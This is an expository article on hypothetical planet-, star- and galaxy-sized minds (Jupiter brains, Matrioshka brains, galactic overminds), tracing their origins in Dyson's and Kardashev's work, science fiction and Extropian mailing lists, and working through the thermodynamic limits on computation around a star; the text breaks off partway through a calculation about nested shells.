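# Matrioshka Brains, Galactic Overminds and Other Hypothetical Giant Minds in Debates about Superintelligence

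## What these giant minds are and how they are compared

Matrioshka brains, Jupiter brains and galactic overminds are hypothetical intelligences the size of a star system, a planet and a galaxy, respectively. Nobody has built or detected one. The ideas come from science fiction, a 1960 proposal for finding aliens by their waste heat, and 1990s mailing lists where technological optimists discussed the far future. Writers on artificial intelligence often mention them when discussing superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. "Giant mind" is a convenient general name for any hypothetical intelligence of planetary size or larger.

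People usually bring up giant minds to answer someone who doubts that a machine could ever be much cleverer than a human. They argue that a human brain is a kilogram and a half of tissue running on about 20 watts, that physics seems to allow a computer powered by an entire star, and that human intelligence therefore cannot be anywhere near the top of the scale. The Matrioshka brain, the best-known star-sized computer, was compared with human minds from the start. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a message to a mailing list, credited it with between 1,000 and 10,000 trillion times the thought capacity of the whole human population. The idea still circulates, as Toohey (2026), in *A computer the size of a star would nest Dyson spheres*, retold it for a general audience in June 2026, and an essay in Nautilus mentions scientists who think that superintelligent AIs might build structures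 around stars.

The argument begins with energy and ends with intelligence. Whether it works depends on the steps in between.

### Dyson's sphere and Kardashev's types

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, asked how astronomers might notice a civilisation that never sent a signal. He reasoned that population and industry growing at 1 percent a year would expand by a factor of 10¹² in roughly 3,000 years, by which time a species like ours would want the full output of its star and the mass of a large planet. To show that this was plausible, Dyson calculated that taking Jupiter apart would require about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a shell at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would come to 200 grams per square centimetre, forming a layer two to three metres thick with room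 for living space and machinery. The shell would absorb starlight on the inside and release the same energy as heat from an outer surface at 200 to 300 kelvin, so astronomers would see a dark object glowing in the infrared.

Dyson described a habitat, which he called an artificial biosphere, and his article contains nothing about computing. He argued only that others may have built one, not that humans would, yet a few paragraphs later he expected any intelligent species to surround its star with one within a few thousand years of industrialising. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), he called the whole idea "a little joke" in 2008.

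Readers of Dyson's article pictured a solid ball. In a review of the subject, the astronomer Jason Wright (2020) recounts that Dyson replied to letters by calling a rigid shell or ring mechanically impossible. He had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. Some writers therefore call the shell a "Dyson sphere" and Dyson's actual proposal a "Dyson swarm". Wright uses "Dyson sphere" for any mass of artificial material around a star that gives off a lot of waste heat, and this broader sense is the useful one here. He notes that Dyson credited the idea to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*, and that the name "Dyson sphere" apparently first appeared in a 1964 paper by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev.

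That paper is the source of the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. Kardashev wanted to know how strong a transmitter must be to send a signal across the galaxy, so he sorted possible senders by their energy supply. Ćirković (2016) reprints the original wording. Type I is a civilisation near Earth's level at the time, using about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II harnesses the output of its own star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Kardashev gave a completed Dyson sphere as an example. Type III has the energy of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

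Most people now meet a revised version. Carl Sagan proposed in 1973 to set Type 1 at 10¹⁶ watts and to separate the types by factors of ten billion, which allows fractions:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, with P in watts.

Ventura (2026) points out in *The Kardashev Scale Doesn't Describe Aliens. It Describes Us* that humanity uses about 19 terawatts (1.9 × 10¹³ watts), nearly five times Kardashev's original Type I, but scores only 0.73 on Sagan's revised scale. The remaining 0.27 represents a more than 500-fold increase in power.

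### Planet, star, galaxy

Giant minds were later imagined as computers. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the neuroscientist and futurist Anders Sandberg (1999) defined a Jupiter brain as a computing system "on the planetary scale or beyond". A designer who cares about speed would pack the parts together and keep the machine to roughly the size of a planet to limit signal delay. No signal can travel faster than light, so the faster the machine thinks, the more steps it could complete while waiting for a signal from its far side.

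Perry Metzger probably coined the name, but this is unconfirmed. He belonged to the Extropians, a 1990s movement of enthusiasts for life extension and advanced technology. Sandberg says the name "likely" came from Metzger, but four months earlier Sandberg had traced the idea to Keith Henson's scheme for turning Jupiter into hardware that would run copies of Henson. Bradbury (1999), in *Meme trace*, replied that Henson claimed no ownership. He added that the first use seemed to have been on a private Extropian list, so only someone with its archives could settle the matter.

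Robert Bradbury, who wrote on technology and the future, proposed a bigger design called the Matrioshka brain. It is a star-powered computer made of Dyson spheres nested around a star like Russian dolls, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. The biography *Robert J. Bradbury* on Kris Yotam's wiki dates the idea to discussions of Jupiter brains in late 1997 and the detailed manuscript to July 1999. In a message that month, he explained that an idea needs a cool name to become popular, and cited "black holes" as the precedent. He also declared Jupiter brains obsolete. However, the two designs have different strengths, since a Jupiter brain gives up most of a star's energy to keep its signals quick, while a Matrioshka brain accepts long delays to use nearly all of that energy.

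Both designs call for "computronium". The astronomer David Darling's encyclopedia entry *Matrioshka brain* defines it as material engineered atom by atom to process information. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014), uses the word more loosely, for whatever hardware a simulated character runs on. Computronium is not available in either sense, and in a design for a giant mind the word is a placeholder for a working computer.

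A galactic overmind is a hypothetical single mind formed from the intelligences or computers of a whole galaxy. No single origin for the phrase has turned up. "Overmind" on its own comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*. The novelist David Brin (2025) groups it with Isaac Asimov's "Galaxia" among mid-century stories in which humanity could escape nuclear war only by merging into one consciousness. "Galactic overmind" may combine Clarke's word with Asimov's galactic scale, but that is a guess. The closest thing to a definition is *Galaxy Brain*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the shared science-fiction world Orion's Arm, which describes one being with parts spread across a galaxy. According to the entry, without wormholes, messages inside it would take tens of thousands of years and its highest level of thought would be very slow. The phrase is not based on an engineering proposal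 comparable to Bradbury's, so claims about what an overmind could do have less support.

### What "superintelligent" means

The standard definitions of superintelligence do not mention size or any of these objects. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. A machine that fits in one building could meet this definition, and a planet-sized computer could fail to meet it if all it did was multiply numbers. Good observed that machines in 1965 had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination.

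In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, describes the second form as many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many general domains. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines the third as a mind at least as fast as a human one and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the gap between humans and other animals. Extra time would not close that gap, since a dog would not work out calculus even in a thousand years.

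A larger computer by itself mainly provides the collective form of superintelligence, and only if someone already has a program that thinks about as well as a person. Doubling the hardware then lets twice as many copies of that program run.

Extra hardware does much less for speed. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*, the speed advantages Bostrom relies on are components ten million times faster than neurons and signals about two million times faster than those in nerves, and neither requires a bigger machine. Extra hardware can speed up a single train of thought only if the thinking can be split into parts that run in parallel. In an example from the notes, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would.

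Most people who say that humans are far from the top have quality in mind, and raw size does not supply it. Larger neural networks have turned out to be more capable in practice. The hardware made that improvement possible, but developers still had to train the networks on a great deal of data, with methods that took decades to find.

Bostrom can reply that although the three forms differ in what they can do directly, any one of them could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. A vast crowd of human-level researchers, for instance, might invent the better mind. It is hard to say how much a crowd speeds up invention, and readers of the notes disagreed sharply about it. One commenter, PhilGoetz, had counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He concluded that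 adding scientists now achieves close to nothing. Others answered that early workers had taken the easy discoveries, and a physicist described this happening in graphene research, where each publishable experiment was much harder than the last. One participant conceded that counts of discoveries fit either explanation. Under both, a billion times as many researchers would produce less than a billion times as much progress.

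### Watts, operations and intelligence

People can compare power with more confidence than any other quantity. The figures below are rounded, and the last column shows each one divided by the 20 watts of a human brain.

| System | Power (watts) | Number of brains that power could run |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 20 | 1 |
| A very large AI data centre, 2026 | about 10⁹ | 50 million |
| All human brains | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 8.3 billion |
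| All human energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 trillion |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| The Milky Way | about 10³⁷ | 5 × 10³⁵ |

The table ranks the brains by their energy supply, not by their mental ability. Two conversions are needed to get from power to thought.

The first conversion is from power to computation. A computer's operations per second equal its watts multiplied by the operations it gets from each joule. Operations per joule depend on the hardware and have risen enormously since the 1960s, so a modern phone does more computing than older machines that filled a room and drew far more power. A data centre drawing as much power as 50 million brains may therefore do more or less computing than those brains. The answer depends on how many operations a brain performs, and researchers disagree about that. In *How Long Before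 Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) worked through several estimates of the brain's processing power, and treated the hardware to match it and the software to run on it as further questions.

The second conversion, from computation to intelligence, depends on software. A processor running an empty loop performs as many operations per second as one proving a theorem. Brain size is a rough parallel, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's without making the elephant more intelligent. Intelligence also has no agreed unit, so "a million times smarter" is much harder to define than "a million times the power."

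Bradbury's comparison shows how easily different quantities can be confused. He estimated that a Matrioshka brain would have 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times humanity's "thought capacity". The Sun's output divided by the power of all human brains is about 2 × 10¹⁵. However he reached his figure, it is about what one gets by comparing energy supplies and assuming that a star-sized computer would get as much thought from each joule as a brain does. It might get far more, or none if it lacked the right program. If the assumption held exactly, the computer would be equivalent to about two quadrillion human populations thinking at once. That would be collective superintelligence on an enormous scale, but no single thought in it would necessarily be beyond a human being.

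Some researchers distinguished between these quantities. Sagan, who did most to popularise the power scale, proposed a separate scale for the information a civilisation stores. Sandberg's study of planet-sized computers focuses on physics, so it sets aside what he calls "software limits", such as the difficulty of a problem and the ability to write efficient and correct programs, though he thought them important. His results therefore put limits on how much a giant computer could process, but don't establish how intelligent it would be.

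The evidence on giant minds comes in several kinds. Novels and speculative philosophy show what people have been able to imagine, sometimes in great detail. Engineering sketches and the laws of physics indicate what a star or a planet could power, cool and hold together, and how long signals would take to travel between its parts. Mathematics and measurements of existing systems bear on what extra computing can achieve. Forecasts and searches of the sky concern whether anyone will build such a mind, or already has. Psychologists' experiments can test how a picture of a star-sized brain affects a viewer's judgement.

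## How fiction and speculative philosophy describe them

Writers described minds bigger than a planet decades before anyone sketched a computer of that size. Some wrote stories and others made forecasts, and they borrowed from each other so freely that the two kinds of writing are sometimes hard to tell apart.

### How the minds form

Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker*, the 1937 novel that Dyson credited for the idea of his sphere, describes minds that form in stages. On a few planets, people outgrow war and link telepathically until each planet has a single mind. These worlds surround their stars with rings of artificial planets and join into larger minds. Late in history, when many stars are already dead, a whole galaxy shares one mind. About twenty galaxies then form the beginnings of a mind for the entire cosmos, but it stays crippled and immature because the universe is running down faster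 than this mind can grow.

In the novel, telepathy joins the minds, and distance does not weaken it. This assumption was less eccentric in 1937 than it is now. *Psychic Connection and the Twentieth-Century British Novel* (2024) points out that J. B. Rhine's experiments at Duke University were then giving telepathy some academic standing. Other laboratories later failed to reproduce his results.

In *Star Maker*, Stapledon also worked out what would happen to giant minds without telepathy. Before the stars form, his universe contains vast clouds of gas that are dimly conscious and can signal only with light and gravity. A message takes thousands of years to spell out and millions to arrive. As space expands, replies take longer, until each cloud is isolated.

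The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described a similar convergence and meant it literally. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published posthumously in 1955, he argued that human thought forms a layer around the Earth, the "noosphere", just as living things form the biosphere. He expected this layer to grow denser and more unified until it reached a final "Omega Point" in God. The physicist Frank Tipler later borrowed the name for a theory about computing at the end of the universe. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), the change takes one generation. Human children develop psychic powers, lose their separate personalities and leave to join the Overmind, which has already absorbed many other species.

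In Isaac Asimov's story *The Last Question* (1956), the giant mind is a computer. Two of its attendants ask whether entropy, the running down of the universe, can ever be reversed, but the computer lacks the data to answer. Over trillions of years, its successors grow more powerful while taking up less ordinary space, until the last lies wholly in "hyperspace" and the human race has merged with it.

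The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem paid more attention to the engineering. His *Imaginary Magnitude* contains the fictional lectures of Golem XIV, a supercomputer that the Pentagon has handed over to MIT. Golem says that a mind's need for power rises steeply with its level. A mind twelve levels up would need an ocean to cool it. One at the eighteenth level would melt the continents, so it would have to leave the Earth and settle in a ring around the Sun with its energy collectors facing inward. Telltale Books' *Lecture XLIII—About Itself* dates this lecture to August 1981, eighteen years before Bradbury's Matrioshka brain.

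Golem doubts that a mind could keep expanding, because signal delay would make a system thousands of light years across think inefficiently. The most ambitious minds therefore contract. To think faster, they pack their matter as tightly as a neutron star, the crushed core of a dead star, and end up close to becoming black holes. This is a much more extreme version of the trade-off between a Jupiter brain and a Matrioshka brain.

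Lem also questioned whether a mind can simply be scaled up. In Golem's account, a growing brain keeps running into "zones of silence", where its old abilities fail before the new ones work. Evolution cannot cross such a zone, because an animal stuck in the middle would die. Golem crossed one by dividing itself into two parts, one of which rebuilt the other. It could not know beforehand whether it would emerge, and its predecessor, Golem XIII, failed to do so.

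Later novelists wrote with computers in mind from the start. The Solid State Entity in David Zindell's *Neverness* (1988) is a goddess whose brain consists of moon-sized parts scattered through a nebula. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Dyson Sphere* lists her as an early example of computing on this scale. According to the same entry, Colin Kapp's Cageworld novels had already filled the solar system with concentric Dyson spheres in the 1980s. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, superhuman minds called "Powers" grow out of ordinary civilisations that move to the edge of the galaxy. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), the solar system's planets are dismantled to make a Matrioshka brain. Its eventual occupants descend partly from automated companies and financial software, and human beings become refugees.

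### One self or many, and what it wants

| Work | One self or many? | What does it want? | How much can humans understand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapledon, *Star Maker* | One, shared by members who keep their own selves | To know its creator | Fragments, which the narrator half forgets |
| Teilhard, the noosphere | One, in which each person becomes more distinct | Union with God | Its general direction |
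| Clarke, the Overmind | One, in which individuals dissolve | Unknown, apart from gathering species | Almost nothing |
| Asimov, *The Last Question* | One, after humanity merges with it | To answer the question | The question, but nobody is left to hear the answer |
| Lem, Golem XIV | Several separate minds on different levels | Knowledge | Whatever Golem can simplify |
| Vinge, the Powers | Many | Mostly unknown, though one wants conquest | A little, until they stop replying |
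| Stross, *Accelerando* | Many, in competition | Resources and trade | Very little |

A mind's size does not settle any of these questions. Older works tend to describe a giant mind as a single self, while works written after the arrival of home computers tend to describe a crowd of selves. This probably reflects the technology and politics of each period more than any discovery about minds.

Their motives differ even more, so people can cite good novels for saintly, indifferent or ruthless giant minds. The wisest worlds in *Star Maker* could stop an aggressive empire after it has wiped out two peaceful planets, yet they calmly wait for it to destroy a third. The human narrator is horrified, but the victims are calm too, because they and the wisest worlds care more about understanding the cosmos than about staying alive. Golem neither loves people nor wants their love, but it promises not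 to defend itself if they decide to smash it. The minds in *Accelerando* need the planets for raw material.

In a comment on Golem XIV, Lem said that writing the book had led him to think a brain can be separated from a personality. Golem calls itself "Nobody", and taking on a particular character would only constrain its thinking. If a brain can exist without a personality, the question "what does it want?" may not have the sort of answer people expect, because they are picturing a person with greater intelligence.

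### The authors who meant it

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) that competition would produce giant minds. Intelligent machines would spread through space until little empty territory remained. After that, they could get ahead only by making better use of the matter they already held, so they would keep shrinking their machinery until all of it was computing. The argument assumes that the competition never ends, whether by agreement or because somebody wins.

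Moravec then counted how many minds would fit:

- The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. At 100 atoms per bit, they could store 10⁵⁴ bits.
- A human mind takes up less than 10¹⁵ bits. With a simulated body and surroundings it needs about 10¹⁸.
- A city of a million such people needs 10²⁴ bits, so the solar system has room for 10³⁰ cities.

This is a hundred million times the number of stars he gave for the visible universe. The arithmetic is right, but it gives the number of minds that could be stored, not the number that could think at once. Almost all the atoms he counted are in the Sun, which cannot both store the minds and power them. The planets alone have about 10⁵⁴ atoms, enough to store 10²⁸ cities or 10³⁴ people. On hardware as efficient as a brain, sunlight could run only about 2 × 10²⁵ people, so only one in 500 million could be thinking at any moment. Better hardware would raise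 that share, but his count of atoms is not enough to calculate by how much.

Moravec expected many superminds rather than a single overmind. They would trade memory and computing time in something like a free market, where the unsuccessful would shrink or merge with others. An uploaded human would be as clumsy there as a deep-sea diver among dolphins, and would feel pressure to replace one mental part after another until nothing human remained. He thought the winners' concerns would be as far above ours as ours are above those of bacteria. Yet he also expected them to replay human history so often and in such detail that the present moment is "almost certainly" a replay. That conclusion depends on what the superminds find interesting, and we have little hope of guessing that if their concerns are so far above ours.

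The idea's best-known slogan, "the universe wakes up", comes from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who used it to name the last of six epochs of history. In that epoch, intelligence spreads out from the Earth and turns ordinary matter into computing material, at a pace that depends on whether anything can get around the speed of light. Kurzweil's main evidence was a century of falling prices for calculation. That trend is good evidence about the next few generations of computers, but very weak evidence about how quickly anyone can colonise a galaxy, which it doesn't measure.

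On the Extropians' mailing list, where Bradbury promoted his Matrioshka brain, a single message could contain both a forecast and an idea for a story. One example is *Fractal Tardis Brains* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known people warning about AI, wrote when he was 19. A news story about physics had convinced him that Jupiter brains could be folded into pockets of space that are bigger on the inside, like the time machine in *Doctor Who*, and then nested inside one another. He wrote that this made the "computational origami" in Zindell's fiction look more plausible. He also doubted that intelligence had any ceiling, because human scientists pushed back the apparent limits of physics every couple of years. Some limits do move like that, especially practical ones, but the speed of light has not moved since Einstein made it a limit in 1905. Yudkowsky also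 recommended the idea for its science-fiction potential in the same message, so it is hard to say how much of it he believed.

### Can a writer portray a mind above his own?

Early in his career, Vinge proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the editor John W. Campbell replied, "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to agree, and in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he reported that writers who carefully extrapolated technology were running into "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place superhuman beings millions of years away, as Stapledon did, but Vinge now said he would be surprised if such beings arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

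Vinge thought some superhuman minds were harder to imagine than others. His "weak superhumanity" is what Bostrom later called speed superintelligence. His "strong superhumanity" is closer to Bostrom's quality superintelligence. Vinge suspected that parts of a strongly superhuman mind could be copied and merged, so that a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem. He complained that most speculation covers only the weak kind.

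The novels mostly support his view. Vinge told Strange Horizons that readers can often see where an author has added something to keep a story's background intelligible. In his own novel, he added a law of nature that lets machines of superhuman intelligence work only in the outer galaxy, so humans can have adventures further in. Clarke never lets the Overmind speak, and its servants, who do speak, don't understand it. Stapledon's narrator apologises that he can no longer remember the best parts. Canavan (2016), in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration*, places *Star Maker* among attempts to put history into terms a human mind can grasp, which often expand to include the whole cosmos. Stapledon visibly struggles whenever he has to say what the cosmic mind is thinking about.

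Lem took the bigger risk and let the superhuman mind lecture for many pages. The lectures are brilliant, but Golem admits that it is making assertions because the proofs will not fit into human language. *To Hear the Other* reads the story as one of failed communication, in which the lecture halls slowly empty and Golem realises that it cannot make itself understood. Lem rejected Golem's dismissal of human emotion, but said that most of its opinions were his own, seen through a magnifying projector. His admission is good evidence for Vinge's claim, because he tried harder than any other author to get around it.

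A writer does have some advantages over his characters. He can spend a month on a reply that a character gives in a second, and he can ask experts. His detective can be right every time because he chose the murderer first. Lem has Golem tease philosophers for making locks to fit the keys they already have, and novelists routinely do the same. An author who plays chess badly can give a character superhuman moves by copying a game from a chess program. These methods can convey speed, wide knowledge and success, but they can't supply an insight that neither the author nor anyone he can consult has had. Vinge's claim is therefore overstated for weak superhumanity but about right for the strong kind.

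### Predicting the moves and predicting the result

Someone who cannot imagine what a much better mind would think may still be able to predict something about it. A novice playing chess against a grandmaster can be almost certain that he will lose, even though he cannot predict the grandmaster's moves. If he could predict them reliably, he could play them himself and would be a grandmaster too.

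The Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, quantifies this. If an opponent is rated D points higher, a player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), with a win worth one point and a draw half. Without understanding a grandmaster's plans, one can therefore predict that a novice rated 1,000 will average about 0.00018 points per game against a grandmaster rated 2,500, or one point in every 5,600 games.

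A chess novice can predict that he will lose to a grandmaster because he knows what counts as winning and that his opponent wants to win. He can also rely on the grandmaster's rating, which summarises hundreds of earlier games. A giant mind has no such record, and the works above differ on what it would want. The starting position also matters. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks may lose to a decent club player, and the best player in the world cannot beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play guarantees at least a draw. The chess analogy therefore supports only the conditional prediction that if a vastly more capable mind wants something, and if physics and its starting position allow it, the mind will probably get it by a route nobody foresaw. Applying that prediction to a giant mind requires separate evidence about what the mind wants and what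 its circumstances allow.

### What a story is evidence for

Yudkowsky later became suspicious of the habit he had shown in 1999. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that people who heard about advanced AI kept asking whether it would be like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, trace his name for the mistake to a 2003 talk.

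He argues in part that storytellers and forecasters have different jobs. A film in which humanity suddenly dies out without a fight would be dull, however likely the event. A more serious problem is that stories don't include probabilities. A forecaster can answer "I don't know", but a novelist has to decide what happens next, and each detail added to make a scene vivid also makes it less likely to come true. Ten independent details that are each 80 percent likely have only an 11 percent chance of all being right.

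He also objected to letting a film choose the question. Suppose it takes 100 bits of evidence to single out a specific scenario, with each bit halving the number of possibilities. After 98 bits, only four candidates are left. Someone who starts by asking "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped the first 98 bits. Viewers remember the film as though it were a case from history, even though they don't believe it. Yudkowsky caught himself doing this too. In an argument about brain implants, somebody cited a weak character from one of Vinge's novels. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character did not exist. The only evidence was Vinge's decision to write him that way, which might be weak evidence as an expert's opinion.

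The best reply uses Yudkowsky's own point about the 98 bits. If the hard part is finding the right possibility, people who spend their lives inventing possibilities help with it. Stapledon put rings of artificial worlds around stars, and Dyson turned the picture into something astronomers could look for. Lem's zones of silence are another useful possibility, because people who imagine intelligence as a smooth scale tend not to ask whether a mind might get worse for a while as it grows. In *Accelerando*, giant minds stay at home because they can't bear the poor data connections further from their star. Few people would think of that explanation for why we see no sign of aliens without reading it first.

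This is a good defence of reading science fiction, but it does not give a story more weight as a forecast. *Star Maker* also has conscious stars that perform a sacred dance, and nothing in the novel shows that the rings are the idea worth taking seriously. Dyson had to work that out by calculating mass, energy and temperature. A story cannot even establish that something is physically possible, since an author can invent hyperspace to suit the plot.

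The agreement among the many writers who imagined giant minds is weak evidence, because they didn't come to the idea independently. Clarke acknowledged a large debt to Stapledon, Vinge cited *Star Maker* in his 1993 essay, and Yudkowsky was reading Zindell and Vinge.

Some of the passages contain arguments that readers can check without relying on the plot. Golem's claim that a large enough mind would need an ocean to cool it is about power and heat, so an engineer can test it.

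## Nested shells around a star and the limit set by heat

A computer turns almost all the power it uses into heat. On Earth, air or water can carry the heat away, which is why Lem's Golem imagined cooling a large mind with an ocean. A computer in orbit around a star can cool itself only by radiating heat. If it uses all of the star's light, it must radiate as much power as the star emits. Physicists can use this requirement to calculate how hot a machine of a given size will be and how much computing it can do.

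### Bradbury's plan

In his 1999 manuscript, Robert Bradbury assumed that a Matrioshka brain would have about 10²⁶ watts of power, roughly the Sun's output, and about 10²⁶ kilograms of building material, his estimate of the useful amount in a solar system. That mass is close to Neptune's and more than eight times that of the four rocky planets combined, so the builders would also have to mine the giant planets.

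The machine consists mainly of collectors that turn light or heat into electricity, processors that compute, storage that holds data, and radiators that shed heat. These parts orbit the star in layers that get cooler with distance, and the radiators in each layer face outward to pass its heat to the next. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a December mailing-list message, Bradbury (1999) said that each layer should orbit as close to the star as it could without melting, to keep signal paths short. Different layers would therefore need different materials, such as titanium carbide, aluminium oxide, diamond, silicon and superconductors. The outermost layer would be little warmer than empty space, which is at about 2.7 kelvin.

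Bradbury wanted nested layers partly to waste less of a star's energy. He estimated that a single layer of computers would use about 30 percent of the star's power, while nested layers might use 80 to 90 percent. He also wanted to make good use of a solar system's limited supply of each chemical element, and layers at different temperatures could use different elements.

Bradbury spread the machine out because dense computers are extremely hard to cool. One cubic centimetre of the computers made of molecular machinery that the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Nanosystems* would draw about 100,000 watts. According to Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, pumping coolant through that cube would take tens of percent of its power, and in a solid computer the size of a planet, pumping would take more than 99.999 percent. Even in the spread-out design, he thought the radiators and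 cooling fluid would probably weigh far more than the computers, though he admitted that somebody still had to work out the details.

Self-replicating factories would do the construction. If a one-tonne factory and all its copies kept copying themselves, their total mass would reach 10²⁶ kilograms after 77 doublings. This calculation assumes, without explaining how, that a factory could mine its own ore and make all its own parts, including its computer chips. Nobody has built a factory that can do this.

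Bradbury warned readers that nobody had reviewed the manuscript, and in the December messages he called it "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. He expected nanoassembly, the manufacture of products atom by atom, to arrive between 2010 and 2015, and it did not. This is a good reason to distrust his timetable, especially since he took his computer designs from Drexler's book, which assumes this kind of manufacturing. The missed date does not change the physics of heat that would limit a Matrioshka brain.

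Like Dyson's original sphere, each layer would have to be a swarm of separate objects. In his 2020 review, Wright showed that a star would exert no net gravitational pull on a rigid shell around it, because the pulls on the shell's different sides cancel. If something nudged the shell off centre, nothing would bring it back, and it could drift until it hit the star. Another team had argued that the pressure of starlight would push the shell back into place, but that force cancels too, and they later corrected their paper. The formulas below still use a shell of uniform thickness because it simplifies the calculations.

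### From one erased bit to a whole star

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without keeping a record of what was there. Two possible states have become one, so the cell is more orderly than before. The total disorder in the world, which physicists call entropy, cannot fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least as much as the cell lost, which is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). At temperature T, adding that much entropy means releasing heat of at least

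E = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. A colder computer can erase more bits with the same energy. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) explains that the principle also covers computers with three-valued digits. Such a digit takes more energy to erase but holds proportionally more information, so changing the number system does not help. A machine that hardly ever erased anything could compute more with the same energy, but it would be slower and need extra circuits.

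The next step is to find the temperature of a shell. It cannot store a star's output for long, because the accumulated energy would eventually tear it apart, so it has to radiate exactly as much as it absorbs. The power radiated by a surface is proportional to its area and to the fourth power of its temperature. Setting the star's output equal to the shell's gives

T = Tₛ √(Rₛ / R),

where Tₛ and Rₛ are the temperature and radius of the star, and R is the radius of the shell. The Sun's surface is at 5,772 kelvin, and the Earth orbits at 215 times the Sun's radius. The square root of 215 is about 14.7, so a complete shell at the Earth's distance (1 astronomical unit, or au) would be at 394 kelvin, or 121 °C. The Earth is much cooler because it catches sunlight over a disc and radiates from a whole sphere, which has four times the area.

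Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, combined these two ideas to find how many bits a shell could erase each second. Starlight carries some entropy when it arrives, and the cooler radiation leaving the shell carries more. The difference is the most that computing inside the shell can add. Radiation of power L at temperature T carries entropy away at a rate of (4/3)L/T. The 4/3, which his 2020 review had missed, is there because light exerts pressure, and it lets radiation remove a third more entropy than ordinary heat flow would. Subtracting the incoming entropy from the outgoing entropy and dividing by k ln 2 per erasure gives the rate

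r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/Tₛ).

The last bracket is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat taken in at temperature Tₛ that any engine can turn into work if it releases the rest at T. For a shell at 394 kelvin, it is 93 percent. With the Sun's output of 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, the formula gives 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, or 4 × 10⁵⁴ a year. Over the roughly 5 billion years before the Sun becomes a red giant, the total is about 2 × 10⁶⁴.

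Other researchers have reached similar totals with simpler formulas. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, found about 10⁴⁷ bit operations a second for a shell at 290 kelvin. They put this shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, but their own formula gives about 395 kelvin there. A 290-kelvin shell would have to be 1.8 times as far away, though the error hardly affects their total. They also estimated that adding or multiplying two decimal numbers takes about 1,000 bit operations, so the shell could do about 10⁴⁴ such calculations a second.

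In *From Earthbound to Stars*, Jiang and Das (2025) calculated upper limits of about 4 × 10⁴⁶ bits a second for a Matrioshka brain made of diamond and 2 × 10⁴⁶ for one made of aluminium oxide. Diamond's figure is higher only because they ran each material at about 80 percent of the highest temperature it could stand, and diamond's limit is lower. Aluminium oxide would do just as well in a cooler shell further out. All of these totals are within a factor of ten of one another, so the heat limit for a shell of roughly this size is fairly secure, provided the computer has to erase bits.

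### What the inner shells add

The formula can also test Bradbury's main idea, that a second shell should do more computing with the waste heat of the first. Suppose the inner shell is at temperature T₁ and the outer one at T₂. Multiplying out the formula shows that the number of erasures in each shell is proportional to a difference:

- inner shell: 1/T₁ − 1/Tₛ
- outer shell: 1/T₂ − 1/T₁
- both together: 1/T₂ − 1/Tₛ

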